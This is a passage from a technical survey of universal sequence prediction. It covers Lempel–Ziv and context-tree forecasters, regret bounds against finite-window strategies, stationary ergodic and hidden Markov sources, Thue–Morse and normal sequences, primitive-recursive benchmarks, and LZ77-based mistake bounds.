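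Ding, Gorle and colleagues (2025) also generalized the result in *Information-computation trade-offs in non-linear transforms*. They take any forecaster whose average regret against constant probabilities vanishes uniformly over all sequences, and run a separate copy at each node of the Lempel–Ziv tree. The combination matches the best finite-state predictor in the limit. For simple estimators, the running time is proportional to $n$ and the memory is of order $n/\log n$. Context-tree weighting could also serve as the forecaster at each node, but they leave this for future work.

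Convergence can still be slow. The Lempel–Ziv forecaster's excess log loss per outcome over a fixed-order predictor is of order $(\log\log n)/\log n$, by a result that Feder and colleagues call Ziv's inequality. With a suitable maximum depth, context-tree weighting has an excess of about $(L\ln n)/(2n)$. A forecaster with a slow guarantee can still do well in practice. Ding and colleagues report a DNA classifier that trains one Lempel–Ziv forecaster per class and picks the class with the smallest log loss. It equalled or beat DNABERT-2, a neural network with 117 million parameters, on 25 of 28 tasks, using about 1/400 of the training computation. They chose its settings by a search on validation data.

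*Efficient Lempel-Ziv Prediction with the Run-Length BWT* (2026) uses a standard that requires the forecaster to make few mistakes and keep its stored state small whenever the sequence has low complexity.

### How many contexts are too many

The limits above keep the competitor fixed while $n$ grows. Ziv and Merhav let the competitor grow too, allowing context trees with $L_n$ contexts on sequences of length $n$. They show that some forecaster can match the best tree's error rate in the limit, uniformly over all sequences, if and only if $L_n/n$ tends to zero.

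The impossibility proof expands the class by letting a strategy use part of its budget for transient states. The strategy uses each of these once, at the start of the game, and has access to the entire past while in them. For any string of $an$ outcomes, where $a$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1, some strategy with $an$ transient states stores the string in advance and predicts it perfectly. If the string consists of fair coin flips, every forecaster makes $an/2$ errors on average. With $a=1$, the best strategy makes no errors on any sequence.

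The threshold is linear with or without transient states, so it isn't only a consequence of this memorizing. Plain context trees with $an$ contexts include a full window with more than $an/2$ contexts, so the excess error rate is at least $\sqrt{a/2}/14$ by the fair-coin bound for windows.

When $L_n/n$ does tend to zero, Ziv and Merhav's forecaster extends its contexts cautiously. It uses the longest string of recent outcomes that has already occurred at least $M$ times, provided that the string one outcome shorter has already served as the context at least $M$ times. A large $M$ gives each context enough data, but it also keeps the forecaster in short contexts for longer. The excess error rate is at most about

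$$2\sqrt{\frac2M}+\frac{2ML_n}n,$$

and the best $M$, of order $(n/L_n)^{2/3}$, reduces this to about $4.8\,(L_n/n)^{1/3}$. For 11 contexts the bound reaches 0.1 after 1.2 million rounds.

Ziv and Merhav mention that exponential weights over all the competing strategies could converge faster, but they consider this method extremely complex because every strategy would have to run in parallel. For context trees, the half-and-half recursion avoids this by summing over all trees while updating a single path. Its excess of $1.02\sqrt{L_n/n}$ falls to 0.1 for 11 contexts after about 1,150 rounds. Transient states add at most one error each, so they do not affect the threshold here either.

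A variant of Ziv and Merhav's forecaster does not require $n$ as an input. It makes the required number of repetitions depend on the length of the context. If that number is $2^k$ for a context of length $k$, the excess over any fixed window falls like $n^{-1/4}$, much faster than the Lempel–Ziv forecaster's $1/\sqrt{\log n}$. But the guarantee covers growing trees only if $L_n$ increases more slowly than $\log n$.

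When $L_n$ is proportional to $n$, uniform convergence is impossible, but Ziv and Merhav left open whether a forecaster could still catch up eventually on each infinite sequence, at a speed that depends on the sequence. Fair coin flips show that it can't, at least for their class with transient states. With probability 1, any forecaster's error rate on an infinite series of flips tends to 1/2. For each $n$, some strategy with $an$ transient states makes no errors in the first $an$ rounds and, by predicting the more frequent outcome in the remaining rounds, errs in at most half of those. Its error rate is at most $(1-a)/2$, so on almost every sequence the forecaster's error rate is higher by at least $a/2$ in the limit.

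## Why finite-window strategies are a natural benchmark

A regret bound is useful only if some strategy in the comparison class predicts well. Much of the case for finite-window strategies comes from their performance on sequences generated by a random source, although the regret bounds hold without assuming such a source.

### When the model is wrong

Suppose a statistician believes that the data come from an order-$k$ Markov chain with unknown probabilities. Statistical theory provides an estimator for those probabilities, which is also a prediction strategy. Han and colleagues describe what happens if the statistician stops assuming that the data come from such a chain but still uses these strategies as a benchmark.

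The forecaster's regret against every rule in the comparison class is small on every sequence, so it does nearly as well as the best order-$k$ rule even if the model is wrong. If the chain is the true source, the best rule for it depends only on the last $k$ outcomes and therefore belongs to the class. In that case, the forecaster does nearly as well as someone who knows the chain.

On the order-3 chain where the more likely outcome has probability 0.7 after every context, using the fixed ramp instead of the majority rule weakens the guarantee over 10,000 rounds by about one percentage point, but the ramp's guarantee also holds on every other sequence.

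People often predict with models they know to be wrong. Ryabko (2019) recalls in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* how Laplace estimated the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given that it has risen every day for five thousand years. Laplace treated the days as independent trials with one fixed, unknown probability, which is false of sunrises. His rule gives a failure tomorrow a probability of about one in 1.8 million, and we have little reason to trust that number if the assumption is false. But the bound on the rule's regret holds without the assumption. On any sequence of that length, its total log loss is at most 14.4 nats more than that of the best constant probability.

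### Low regret and low loss

A forecaster can have no regret against fixed decisions and still be wrong almost half the time. Han and colleagues mention the common criticism that matching the best fixed decision is uninteresting if even that decision has a large loss. They respond by comparing the forecaster with strategies that react to the outcomes, but the criticism also applies to strategies whose windows are too short.

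Suppose a sequence repeats the same string of 1,000 fair coin flips forever. Each of the eight order-3 contexts occurs about 125 times per repetition, and the outcomes that follow it look like coin flips, so the best order-3 rule can exploit only chance imbalances and errs in about 46% of rounds. The last 15 outcomes, however, have only about a 3% chance of also occurring elsewhere in the string, and even then the same outcome often follows both occurrences, so the best order-15 rule errs in about 0.8% of rounds.

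So one reply is to use longer windows and accept the extra regret. This doesn't always help, since on some sequences no finite-state machine, and hence no window, does better than guessing. But no forecaster has low loss on every sequence, so any promise of low loss has to assume something. With a regret bound, the assumption can be about the sequence alone. If some order-$k$ rule errs in at most a fraction $\delta$ of the rounds, then the ramp's expected error rate is at most

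$$\delta+\frac12\sqrt{\frac{2^k}{n}},$$

whatever produced the sequence. Ryabko studies a similar assumption for log loss, which he calls the "middle case". It requires that the excess loss of some predictor in the class vanishes on the actual source, but the source itself need not belong to the class.

Ryabko still prefers a class large enough to include the source, even if the best achievable loss is then high. His reason is that some classes are useless for building a forecaster. In his example, the class has a separate strategy for each binary sequence $x$ in which the fraction of ones is about $p$. The strategy assigns the probabilities of a coin with bias $p$ as long as the outcomes match $x$, and after the first mismatch it predicts a third symbol forever. On $x$ it loses $h(p)$ bits per outcome, where $h$ is the binary entropy.

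A mixture of these strategies must divide its weight among roughly $2^{n h(p)}$ possible beginnings of length $n$, which adds another $h(p)$ bits per outcome. For $p=0.11$, the mixture loses one bit per outcome instead of half a bit. Yet combining the biased coin, which is not in the class, with predictors that eventually predict only the third symbol is enough to achieve vanishing regret.

Finite windows do not have this problem. Ryabko proves that a mixture over a countable list of probability tables, like the one Vovk uses, has vanishing regret per round against every finite-memory predictor on any data. His warning is still a good reason to check other classes before using them as benchmarks.

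### Stationary ergodic sources

The second argument covers sources that have no finite order. A source is stationary if the probability of a string does not depend on when it occurs. A stationary source is ergodic if the frequencies of strings in almost every sequence converge to their probabilities. A source that picks one of two coins with different biases at the start and tosses it forever is stationary but not ergodic, because each sequence contains tosses of only one coin.

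Let $e_k$ be the lowest error probability of any order-$k$ rule on a stationary source, and $e^*$ the lowest for a predictor that knows the source and its entire past. More information never makes the best prediction worse, so $e_k$ never increases as $k$ grows. It converges to $e^*$ because the probability of the next outcome given the last $k$ outcomes converges to its probability given the whole past.

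*Memory Prediction Excess* (2026) uses the same scale to measure the value of memory, which it defines as how much knowing the past raises the probability of a correct guess. For the even process with $p=2/3$, a window of one or two outcomes raises this probability by 1/6 over the best guess made without the past, and the whole past raises it by 1/4.

Any forecaster whose regret per round vanishes against every order-$k$ rule is then optimal in the limit:

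1. For any $\varepsilon>0$, choose $k$ so that $e_k\le e^*+\varepsilon$.
2. Some fixed order-$k$ rule has error probability $e_k$. By ergodicity, its error rate converges to $e_k$ on almost every sequence.
3. The forecaster's error rate is, in the limit, no higher than that of this rule, and so at most $e^*+\varepsilon$.
4. This holds for every $\varepsilon$, and no forecaster can stay below $e^*$ in the long run.

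The source matters only in the first two steps and in the bound on all forecasters. The Lempel–Ziv forecaster and the growing windows of Feder and colleagues are therefore optimal here without changes.

Györfi, Lugosi and Morvai (1999), in *A simple randomized algorithm for sequential prediction of ergodic time series*, construct a forecaster for this setting. For each $k$ they use a strategy that searches the past for earlier occurrences of the last $k$ outcomes and predicts whichever outcome followed them more often. The forecaster combines these strategies with exponential weights. At rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it starts a new segment and resets all weights. In the segment that starts at round $2^j$, it uses the strategies for $k=1,\dots,2^{j+1}$, with a learning rate suited to the segment's length. They prove that on every stationary ergodic binary source, the average number of errors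 converges to $e^*$ with probability 1.

The restarts let the forecaster run without knowing $n$ or the order of the source. Adding up the exponential-weights bounds for the segments shows that the forecaster makes at most 612 more expected errors than the best of the strategies over the first 16,383 rounds. On the order-3 chain with probabilities of 0.7, the order-3 strategy has an expected regret of at most 42, so the forecaster's total expected regret is at most 654 errors, or about 4% of the rounds.

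But those strategies are unsmoothed majority rules, which can have large regret on an individual sequence, so the theorem doesn't replace a regret bound against order-$k$ rules. The two-layer forecaster built from ramps has a regret of at most 328 against order-3 rules on every sequence with the same number of rounds, but it needs $n$ as an input.

### No rate for all sources

A convergence theorem without a rate may be of little practical use, and no rate holds for all stationary ergodic sources. For a given $n$, consider sources that repeat a fixed string of $n$ bits from a random starting point. Each is stationary and ergodic, and each has $e^*=0$ because the past eventually reveals the whole string. If fair coin flips determine the string, the first $n$ outcomes are also fair coin flips, and every forecaster errs in half of those rounds on average. So for every forecaster and every $n$,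 there is a source with $e^*=0$ on which the forecaster's expected error rate over $n$ rounds is at least 1/2. Ryabko notes that uniform rates are also impossible under log loss.

Every forecaster fails on this example, so it gives no reason to prefer another benchmark to windows. For finite $n$, a forecaster with a suitable ramp still has an expected error rate of at most $e_k+\frac12\sqrt{2^k/n}$. Only the first term depends on the source, and the second is known before the game starts.

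Ryabko proves that it is impossible to compete with every stationary predictor, rather than only those with finite windows, on arbitrary data under log loss. The proof uses a source whose state is a counter. From state $j$ it moves to state $j+1$ with probability 2/3 and back to state 0 with probability 1/3. It outputs the letter $a$ in state 0 and the $j$-th bit of a fixed binary sequence $x$ in state $j\ge1$.

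This source, used to predict $x$ itself, gives each bit that occurs a probability of about 2/3, so it loses about 0.585 bits per outcome. Every sequence $x$ has such a predictor. But an adversary can make any forecaster lose at least one bit per outcome by always choosing the bit that the forecaster considers less likely. The forecaster's regret against the predictor for the resulting sequence is then at least about 0.415 bits per outcome.

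Ryabko also shows that the weaker goal of the middle case cannot be achieved for stationary predictors. The finite-memory class is therefore unusual in being small enough for vanishing regret on all data, yet large enough for the resulting forecaster to be optimal on every stationary ergodic source.

### How much of the past matters

The third argument does give rates, for sources whose past contains limited information about their future. Let $I$ be the mutual information between the two, which is the total amount of log loss that knowing the past would save on the whole future. Sharan and colleagues prove that the best predictions from the last $k$ outcomes have an average excess log loss of at most

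$$\frac Ik$$

over a predictor that knows the source and its entire past. For an average excess of $\varepsilon$, a window of $I/\varepsilon$ outcomes is therefore enough.

The proof uses the same chain-rule argument as the comparison between windows and machines, with $I$ in place of the entropy of the machine's state. Over a block of $k$ outcomes, a predictor that has seen only the outcomes since the block began would reduce its total log loss by at most $I$ if it also knew everything before the block. A window of length $k$ always includes all the earlier outcomes in the block, so its total excess loss over the block is also at most $I$. Pinsker's inequality again turns this into a bound of $\sqrt{I/(2k)}$ on the excess error rate, with $I$ in nats.

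A hidden Markov model has a state that moves at random among $S$ values, and each outcome's probabilities depend on the state. Given the current state, the past contains no further information about the future, so $I\le\ln S$. With 1,000 states, $I$ is at most 6.9 nats, or 10 bits. A predictor that uses only the last 100 outcomes comes within 0.1 bits per outcome of the best possible predictor, and one that uses the last 1,382 comes within five percentage points of the best predictor's error rate.

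The bound does not depend on how quickly the source forgets its past. The repeated string of 1,000 coin flips is a source with 1,000 states that never forgets anything, yet 15 outcomes are enough to locate almost every position in it. (For $k=15$ the general bound on the excess error rate is 0.48, so it can be very loose.)

Sharan and colleagues point out that an optimal predictor can need far more memory than $I$, because for some sources the shortest summary of the past that keeps everything relevant to the future is exponentially longer than $I$. Even for these sources, a window can predict well on average.

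The full lower bound of Sharan and colleagues on the window length covers errors as well as log loss. They arrange $S$ states in a ring, visited in order, and label each state 0 or 1 at random. Each state emits its own label with probability $\frac12+\varepsilon$. Many segments of the ring fit a short window of these noisy outcomes about equally well, so the predictor cannot determine the current state. For large $S$, there is a labelling for which no window shorter than a constant times $(\log S)/\varepsilon^2$ brings the excess error rate below $\varepsilon$. This matches the upper bound up to a constant factor.

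### From known probabilities to a forecaster

So far the window predictor has known the probabilities of the next outcome after each context. For hidden Markov models, Sharan and colleagues show that frequencies from a single sequence are an adequate replacement, even if the source never forgets its starting state. However, the length of that sequence must be exponential in the window length, with the alphabet size $m$ as the base. For a source whose behaviour changes over time, one sequence may not be enough even when $I$ is small, because the right prediction after a context can differ from one round to another.

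Sharan and colleagues describe regret against a fixed set of strategies as a much weaker goal than theirs, since they compare with a perfect predictor. But for stationary sources the two results fit together. The ramp competes with the best order-$k$ rule, which in turn is close to the perfect predictor, so the ramp's expected error rate is at most

$$e^*+\sqrt{\frac{I}{2k}}+\frac12\sqrt{\frac{2^k}{n}} .$$

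For a hidden Markov model with two states and a million rounds, the best choice is $k=11$, which bounds the excess by 0.20. With 1,000 states, a million rounds are too few to give a nontrivial bound. The middle term falls slowly and $k$ has to stay below $\log_2n$, so the bound on the excess is always larger than $\sqrt{I/(2\log_2n)}$.

### Could a cleverer method use less data?

A hidden Markov model with $S$ states and $m$ symbols has only about $S^2+Sm$ parameters, so a forecaster with unlimited computation could learn to predict it from far fewer observations than the window method needs. Sharan and colleagues give evidence that no efficient algorithm can do this for all such models.

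Their construction for binary outcomes is a source that runs in cycles, each consisting of $r$ fair coin flips followed by one or more check bits. Each check bit is the parity of a hidden subset of the $r$ flips, except that noise occasionally reverses it. A predictor who knows the subsets only needs to track the position in the cycle and the parities so far. With $r=20$ and one check bit, 83 states are enough, although there are more than a million possible strings of 20 flips.

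A forecaster that doesn't know the subset has to find it from examples. Without noise, it could do so by solving a system of linear equations after a few dozen cycles. With noise, the problem becomes learning parity with noise, for which the fastest algorithm that Sharan and colleagues cite needs about $2^{r/\log r}$ steps and examples. A window strategy, which tabulates what follows each string, needs on the order of $2^r$, so that algorithm is only a modest improvement.

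For large alphabets the result is sharper. Each symbol now stands for a variable or its negation, a hidden assignment makes the variables true or false, and the check bits are parities of the resulting truth values. To predict the check bits, an algorithm would have to distinguish random systems of constraints from systems with a planted solution. If a conjecture of Feldman and colleagues about the difficulty of that task is true, every algorithm whose running time is polynomial in $m$ needs

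$$m^{\Omega((\log S)/\varepsilon)}$$

observations for an average excess log loss of $\varepsilon$. The window method needs the same number up to a constant factor in the exponent.

Feldman and colleagues proved the conjecture for statistical algorithms, which use only estimated averages over the data, and later work proved it for a broad family of methods based on semidefinite programming. But the hard sources are fragile, because misreading one flip can reverse a check bit. Sharan and colleagues suggest that much less data might be enough for sources that remain predictable when some observations are corrupted. The result therefore makes it unlikely that an efficient method beats windows on every hidden Markov model, but it gives little reason to doubt that one could on natural data.

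### Rare but important rounds

The source with 20 coin flips and one check bit also shows a weakness of the third argument. Suppose noise reverses the check bit 5% of the time. A predictor that ignores the parity then makes an average of 0.45 more errors per 21-round cycle than one that uses it. This raises its error rate by only about two percentage points, even though the predictor is worthless if the check bit is the only outcome that matters.

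Sharan and colleagues concede this and say that for natural language their theorem is a kind of negative result about average error. No single short passage contains the main message of a story, yet a model that ignores long-range structure can achieve a low average error by predicting common words correctly. Their example is *Sunspring*, a short film written by a neural network. Most of its sentences make sense, but it has no overall plot.

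If a fraction $\varphi$ of the rounds is important, the average excess log loss in those rounds can be as high as $I/(k\varphi)$ without violating the theorem's bound. For a source with 1,000 states, a window of 100 outcomes guarantees an average excess of at most 0.1 bits over all rounds. If only one round in a thousand is important, the same guarantee for those rounds requires a window of about 100,000 outcomes.

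Whether this objection is serious depends on how the predictions are used. Sharan and colleagues consider average error appropriate for financial forecasting and for low-level language prediction in text recognition. For other tasks, they propose scoring only selected rounds or giving more credit for rare outcomes. They suspect, however, that finite-window strategies would also do well on a reweighted average.

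Regret bounds extend easily to a selected set of important rounds if the forecaster can recognise those rounds before predicting. It can keep separate counters for them, and its regret over $n'$ such rounds against the best order-$k$ rule is then at most $\frac12\sqrt{2^kn'}$. This bound covers only the important rounds, so low regret in other rounds cannot offset high regret in these. But the best order-$k$ rule may itself predict poorly in the important rounds, and a useful benchmark then has to include strategies with longer memory.

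## Sequences that defeat finite memory, and stronger benchmarks

If a finite-state predictor makes no errors after some round, the sequence must eventually become periodic. While the predictions are right, each state determines the outcome and hence the next state, so a machine with $S$ states returns to an earlier state within $S$ rounds and then repeats the same cycle. Every finite-state machine therefore makes infinitely many errors on a sequence that never becomes periodic. How often it errs depends on the sequence, and two sequences with very short descriptions lie at opposite extremes.

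### The Thue–Morse sequence

The Thue–Morse sequence starts from 0 and grows by replacing every 0 with 01 and every 1 with 10, over and over:

$$0\to01\to0110\to01101001\to\cdots$$

Each string is the beginning of the next, so the process defines a single infinite sequence. If we number the outcomes from 0, outcome $t$ is the parity of the number of 1s in the binary form of $t$.

An order-$k$ rule need only err after contexts that either bit can follow. Frank, Mei and Yang (2025) find in *(Don't) Mind the Gap* that there are only two or four such contexts for every $k\ge1$. For $k=4$, ten of the sixteen possible contexts occur, and either bit can follow only two of them, 0110 and 1001. According to the string frequencies in Balková's *Factor frequencies in generalized Thue-Morse words* (2011), each of these two precedes a sixth of all outcomes, and 0 and 1 follow it equally often. The best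 order-4 rule therefore errs half the time after each, which is a sixth of all rounds in total.

The replacement rule extends this to longer windows. It turns an ambiguous context of length $k$ into one of length $2k$ that occurs half as often, so for $k\ge2$ doubling the window halves the error rate. The best order-$k$ rule errs at the rate

$$\frac{1}{3\cdot2^{j}}\qquad\text{for } 3\cdot2^{j-1}<k\le3\cdot2^{j},$$

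which always lies between $1/(2k)$ and $1/k$.

| Window length $k$ | Contexts that occur | Contexts that either bit can follow | Error rate of the best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 10 | 2 | 1/6 |
| 6 | 16 | 4 | 1/6 |
| 12 | 36 | 4 | 1/12 |
| 25 | 80 | 2 | 1/48 |

The finite-state predictability of the sequence is therefore zero, although no single machine reaches it. The best machine with $S$ states errs at a rate of order $1/S$. For the upper bound, at most $10k/3$ contexts of length $k$ occur, so about that many states are enough to imitate a predictor that uses the last $k$ symbols and errs at a rate of at most $1/k$. For the lower bound, the Thue–Morse sequence never contains a string twice in a row followed by that string's first symbol. A machine with $S$ states that was right in $2S+1$ consecutive rounds would go round a cycle of states often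 enough to produce such a repetition, so it errs at least once in every $2S+1$ rounds.

The small number of contexts also helps the forecaster. A window of 25 outcomes has over 33 million possible contexts, but the ramp's regret depends only on the 80 that occur. If the ramp's width is chosen for 80 contexts, it makes at most about 656 errors in 10,000 rounds, compared with 208 for the best order-25 rule. With the best window for each $n$, this error bound grows like $n^{2/3}$.

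### All binary words in order

Now write down all binary words, the shorter ones first and those of equal length in numerical order:

$$0\;\;1\;\;00\;\;01\;\;10\;\;11\;\;000\;\;001\;\;010\;\cdots$$

The sequence without the spaces is normal, which means that every string of length $k$ has frequency $2^{-k}$. The list of words of length $\ell$ contains each combination of digits once, so every short string occurs equally often at each place within a word. Strings that straddle two words make up a share of about $k/\ell$, which vanishes as the words get longer. (Stopping partway through a list makes no difference in the limit, because only the leading digits of its words are then unbalanced.)

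On a normal binary sequence, every order-$k$ rule errs half the time in the limit, because the strings $c0$ and $c1$ have the same frequency for every context $c$. Feder and colleagues proved that an order-$k$ rule with large enough $k$ comes as close as desired to the error rate of any finite-state machine, so finite-state machines do no better.

Agafonov's theorem (1968) leads to the same conclusion. If a finite automaton reads a normal sequence and uses its state before each outcome to decide whether to select that outcome, the selected outcomes also form a normal sequence, provided there are infinitely many. So 0 and 1 are equally frequent after each state that the automaton visits infinitely often. *A direct proof of Agafonov's theorem* (Carton, 2020) proves the theorem without the usual argument from data compression. Combined with a result of Schnorr and Stimm, the theorem gives an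 exact characterization, stated in *The Agafonov and Schnorr-Stimm theorems for probabilistic automata* (2025): a sequence is normal if and only if no finite automaton predicts it with better-than-average accuracy.

Yet a program of a few lines predicts the list of binary words without error. It stores only the current word and its place in that word, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits. This memory grows slowly but without limit, so a finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of states, cannot store it. The Lempel–Ziv forecaster of Feder and colleagues has growing memory but still does no better than guessing on this sequence, because its phrases are exactly the words in the list, which is the worst case for its regret bound.

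### A list of all primitive-recursive strategies

One response is to enlarge the comparison class. In July 2026, Leshem used the class of primitive-recursive predictors. A primitive-recursive program may contain loops, but it must fix the number of passes before a loop starts, so it always halts. It can count, search the entire past and use any amount of memory that such a program can compute. The class contains all finite-state machines and context trees, and the perfect strategies for both sequences above.

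Leshem's forecaster is a version of exponential weights for an infinite list:

1. A strategy consists of two primitive-recursive programs that turn the past into whole numbers $a$ and $b$. It announces $a/(a+b)$ as the probability of a 1, or 1/2 if both numbers are zero. A syntax check is enough to recognise such programs, so a computer can list all the strategies as $P_0,P_1,P_2,\dots$
2. Strategy $P_e$ has the starting weight $1/((e+1)(e+2))$, and these weights add up to 1.
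3. $P_e$ joins after $e(e+1)/2$ rounds. The forecaster therefore uses only finitely many strategies at a time, and about 141 of them after 10,000 rounds.
4. For the rounds it missed, $P_e$ is charged the forecaster's own loss, so it starts neither ahead nor behind.
5. The learning rate is $2^{-r/2}$ during a stretch of $2^r$ rounds, for $r=0,1,2,\dots$ At the start of each stretch the forecaster recalculates the weights from the total losses, so it doesn't forget which strategies did well.

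After $P_e$ has joined, the forecaster's regret against it is at most

$$\frac{e(e+1)}2+\sqrt n\left(\ln\big((e+1)(e+2)\big)+\frac{2+\sqrt2}8\right)$$

on every sequence. The first term is for the rounds before $P_e$ joined, the logarithm is for its small starting weight, and the rest comes from the learning rate. Since $e$ is fixed while $n$ grows, the regret per round vanishes. On any primitive-recursive sequence the forecaster's error rate tends to zero, because the list includes the program that writes the sequence out.

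The guarantee also helps with random sources whose behaviour changes over time, which a fixed-window predictor may predict poorly. Leshem considers hidden Markov sources whose probabilities vary according to a primitive-recursive rule. On typical sequences from such a source, the forecaster's excess over a predictor that knows the whole rule is of order $\sqrt{n\ln n}$.

This forecaster is impractical for strategies far down the list. A strategy at place 20 adds at most 866 errors over 10,000 rounds, which is tolerable, but one at place 1,000 joins only after 500,500 rounds. If the list runs through programs in order of length, a 30-bit program can be at place one billion, and the forecaster does not use it for about $5\times10^{17}$ rounds. The proof works for any schedule, so strategies could join much faster. With $2^t$ strategies in use by round $t$, a 30-bit program would join within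 about 30 rounds, but the forecaster would have to run a billion programs by that round, and even a single primitive-recursive program can take an astronomically long time to finish.

### The diagonal argument

An adversary with a computer can prevent us from extending the benchmark to every computable predictor. For any computable forecaster, the adversary can build a sequence as follows.

1. Run the forecaster on the outcomes chosen so far, and compute its probability of a 1 to within 1/6.
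2. If the computed value is at least 1/2, let the next outcome be 0. Otherwise let it be 1.
3. Repeat.

The approximation is needed because a computer cannot always decide whether a real number is exactly 1/2. In each round the forecaster gives the actual outcome a probability of less than 2/3, so its expected number of errors over $n$ rounds is at least $n/3$. More accurate approximations bring this bound as close to $n/2$ as desired. But the procedure computes the sequence, so a strategy that runs it makes no errors. The forecaster therefore has a regret of at least $n/3$ against a computable strategy.

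The same construction shows that no primitive-recursive forecaster can compete with all primitive-recursive strategies. Leshem's forecaster can, because it is computable but not primitive-recursive. Some computable sequence defeats it too, but that sequence isn't primitive-recursive, so the strategy that predicts it is not one of those the forecaster has to compete with. No computable forecaster can compete with all computable predictors, since no procedure can list exactly the programs that halt on every input.

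*Solomonoff induction* (2026) calls a predictor universally reliable if it converges to the correct predictions on all computable patterns. Ray Solomonoff's mixture of all computable probability models has this property, but no program can compute it, and the diagonal argument shows that no computable method could replace it. Sequence complexity alone does not create this obstacle. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* points out that a trivial predictor can learn any sequence that ends in 0s forever, however complex its beginning.

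Leshem's main separation theorem shows how much a combination of strategies can gain over its members. It constructs a computable sequence on which every primitive-recursive strategy errs half the time in the limit, while the forecaster makes only $O(\sqrt n\ln n)$ errors. The sequence consists of blocks of length $1^3,2^3,3^3,\dots$ In block $j$, each of the first $j$ deterministic strategies must err in half the rounds, give or take $j^2$ rounds. Such a block always exists, because the fraction of blocks that violate this requirement is at most $2je^{-2j}$.

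However, the forecaster succeeds on this sequence only because every second entry in its list is a table of the sequence's first few blocks. Each table predicts perfectly until it runs out, and by then the next, longer table has joined the combination. The theorem proves that a combination can vastly outperform all its members, but here someone who already knew the sequence arranged the list.

### Classes that no mixture can match

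Enlarging the class can also make its strategies impossible to combine without linear regret. *Things Bayes can't do* (Ryabko, 2016) proves this for a class of coin-like strategies, each of which works on a single sequence. Every Bayesian mixture of these strategies, even one with continuous weights, has regret proportional to $n$ on some sequence, and under log loss a mixture can lose twice as much as necessary.

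Ryabko remarks that one would have to raise the low probabilities that the strategies give to their own sequences, whereas mixing can only lower them. He argues that other ways of combining the strategies, including those in the expert-advice literature, also fail on the example.

Such a failure cannot arise for a countable class, however, because a mixture's log-loss regret against each member stays below a constant set by that member's weight. Countable classes include every class that a computer can list, such as the primitive-recursive strategies. An uncountable class also avoids this failure if a countable part of it approximates every member closely enough that the difference in log loss per round is small on all long sequences. Ryabko proves that this condition is sufficient but not necessary.

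A mixture is also nearly optimal when one of the strategies is the true source. For every class and every forecaster, some mixture of countably many members has expected log loss at most $8\log n$ plus smaller terms above the forecaster's, whichever member generates the data. So mixing is safe if the class contains the true source or if a computer can list the class, but it can fail for a huge class that serves only as a benchmark.

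### Counting mistakes instead of regret

The other response is to drop the comparison class. *Stringological sequence prediction I* (Kosoy, 2026) bounds the total number of mistakes in terms of the sequence's structure. The title refers to stringology, the study of algorithms on strings. The aim is to find a complexity measure that is low for many interesting sequences, and an efficient forecaster that makes few mistakes whenever that measure is low.

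One such measure is automaticity, the number of states of the smallest automaton that outputs $y_t$ after reading the digits of $t$ in some fixed base. Two states are enough for Thue–Morse in base 2, since the automaton tracks only the parity of the 1s. The automaton reads the round number instead of the outcomes, so it is not a finite-state predictor. If an automaton with $a$ states generates the sequence by reading $t$ in base $b$, most significant digit first, Kosoy's forecaster makes $O(ba\log(a+1)\log^2n)$ mistakes.

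The choice of base is arbitrary for most data, and a second measure avoids it. A straight-line program is a set of rules that build one string by joining shorter ones, and its size $g$ is the total number of parts in all the rules. If $U_j$ is the first $2^j$ outcomes of Thue–Morse and $V_j$ is the same string with 0 and 1 exchanged, the rules are

$$U_{j+1}=U_jV_j,\qquad V_{j+1}=V_jU_j .$$

For 1,024 outcomes this gives a program of size 38. Kosoy's second forecaster makes $O(g\log n)$ mistakes, where $g$ is the size of the smallest such program.

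It uses the parsing from LZ77, Lempel and Ziv's 1977 compression method. Each phrase is either the longest string that also starts earlier in the sequence or a symbol that has not occurred before. The first 20 outcomes of Thue–Morse split into 0, 1, 1, 01, 0, 0110, 010 and 1101001. The number of phrases, $z$, is always smaller than $g$.

The forecaster finds all earlier occurrences of the current unfinished phrase and predicts the outcome that followed them most often. When the actual outcome arrives, the forecaster keeps only the occurrences that were followed by that outcome. If none remain, a new phrase begins.

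The last of the eight phrases above shows the process. After its first 1, the forecaster has six earlier 1s to consult. A 0 followed four of them and a 1 followed two, so the forecaster predicts 0 and is wrong. The two remaining occurrences have the same next outcome, which the forecaster predicts correctly. Their outcomes then differ, so the forecaster has to break a tie. After that, only one occurrence is left, and the forecaster uses it to predict correctly until the phrase ends.

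A wrong prediction means that at least half the votes went to other outcomes, so each mistake removes at least half of the occurrences. A phrase starts with fewer than $n$ of them, and the one from which it could have been copied survives to the end. There are therefore at most $\log_2n$ mistakes within a phrase, plus possibly one on its first outcome, which gives a total of at most

$$z\,(1+\log_2n).$$

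In the Thue–Morse sequence, the number of phrases rises by only two each time the length doubles. There are 26 phrases in 10,000 outcomes and 40 in a million.

| On the Thue–Morse sequence | Errors in 10,000 rounds | Errors in 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Best order-10 rule | about 833 | about 83,300 |
| Ramp with the best window for $n$ | at most about 656 | at most about 14,150 |
| LZ77 voting | at most 371 | at most 837 |

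Not every measure of complexity allows a guarantee like this. Kosoy proves that, if computing time is ignored, the number of mistakes can be nearly proportional to the complexity if and only if there are few enough simple strings. Specifically, the logarithm of the number of strings of length $n$ with complexity at most $c$ must be at most $c+1$ times a polynomial in $\log c$ and $\log n$. When this condition holds, a vote among all simple strings that fit the past achieves the guarantee, but it takes exponential time. It is harder to find measures for which a fast method exists.

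### Comparison with the 1992 forecaster

Kosoy contrasts these results with the Lempel–Ziv forecaster of Feder and colleagues. She bounds the number of mistakes, while they bound the regret against order-$k$ rules. On highly compressible sequences, such as those with finite automaticity, her mistake bound is $O(\log^2n)$ and their regret bound is $O(n/\sqrt{\log n})$. Her method also runs in nearly linear time on these sequences, while a simple implementation of theirs does not.

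The bounds differ partly because of the parsing. In the 1978 version, which the older forecaster uses, a phrase can only extend an earlier phrase by one outcome, so $n$ outcomes always have at least about $\sqrt{2n}$ phrases. In LZ77, a phrase can copy any earlier stretch, so there can be as few as order $\log n$ phrases.

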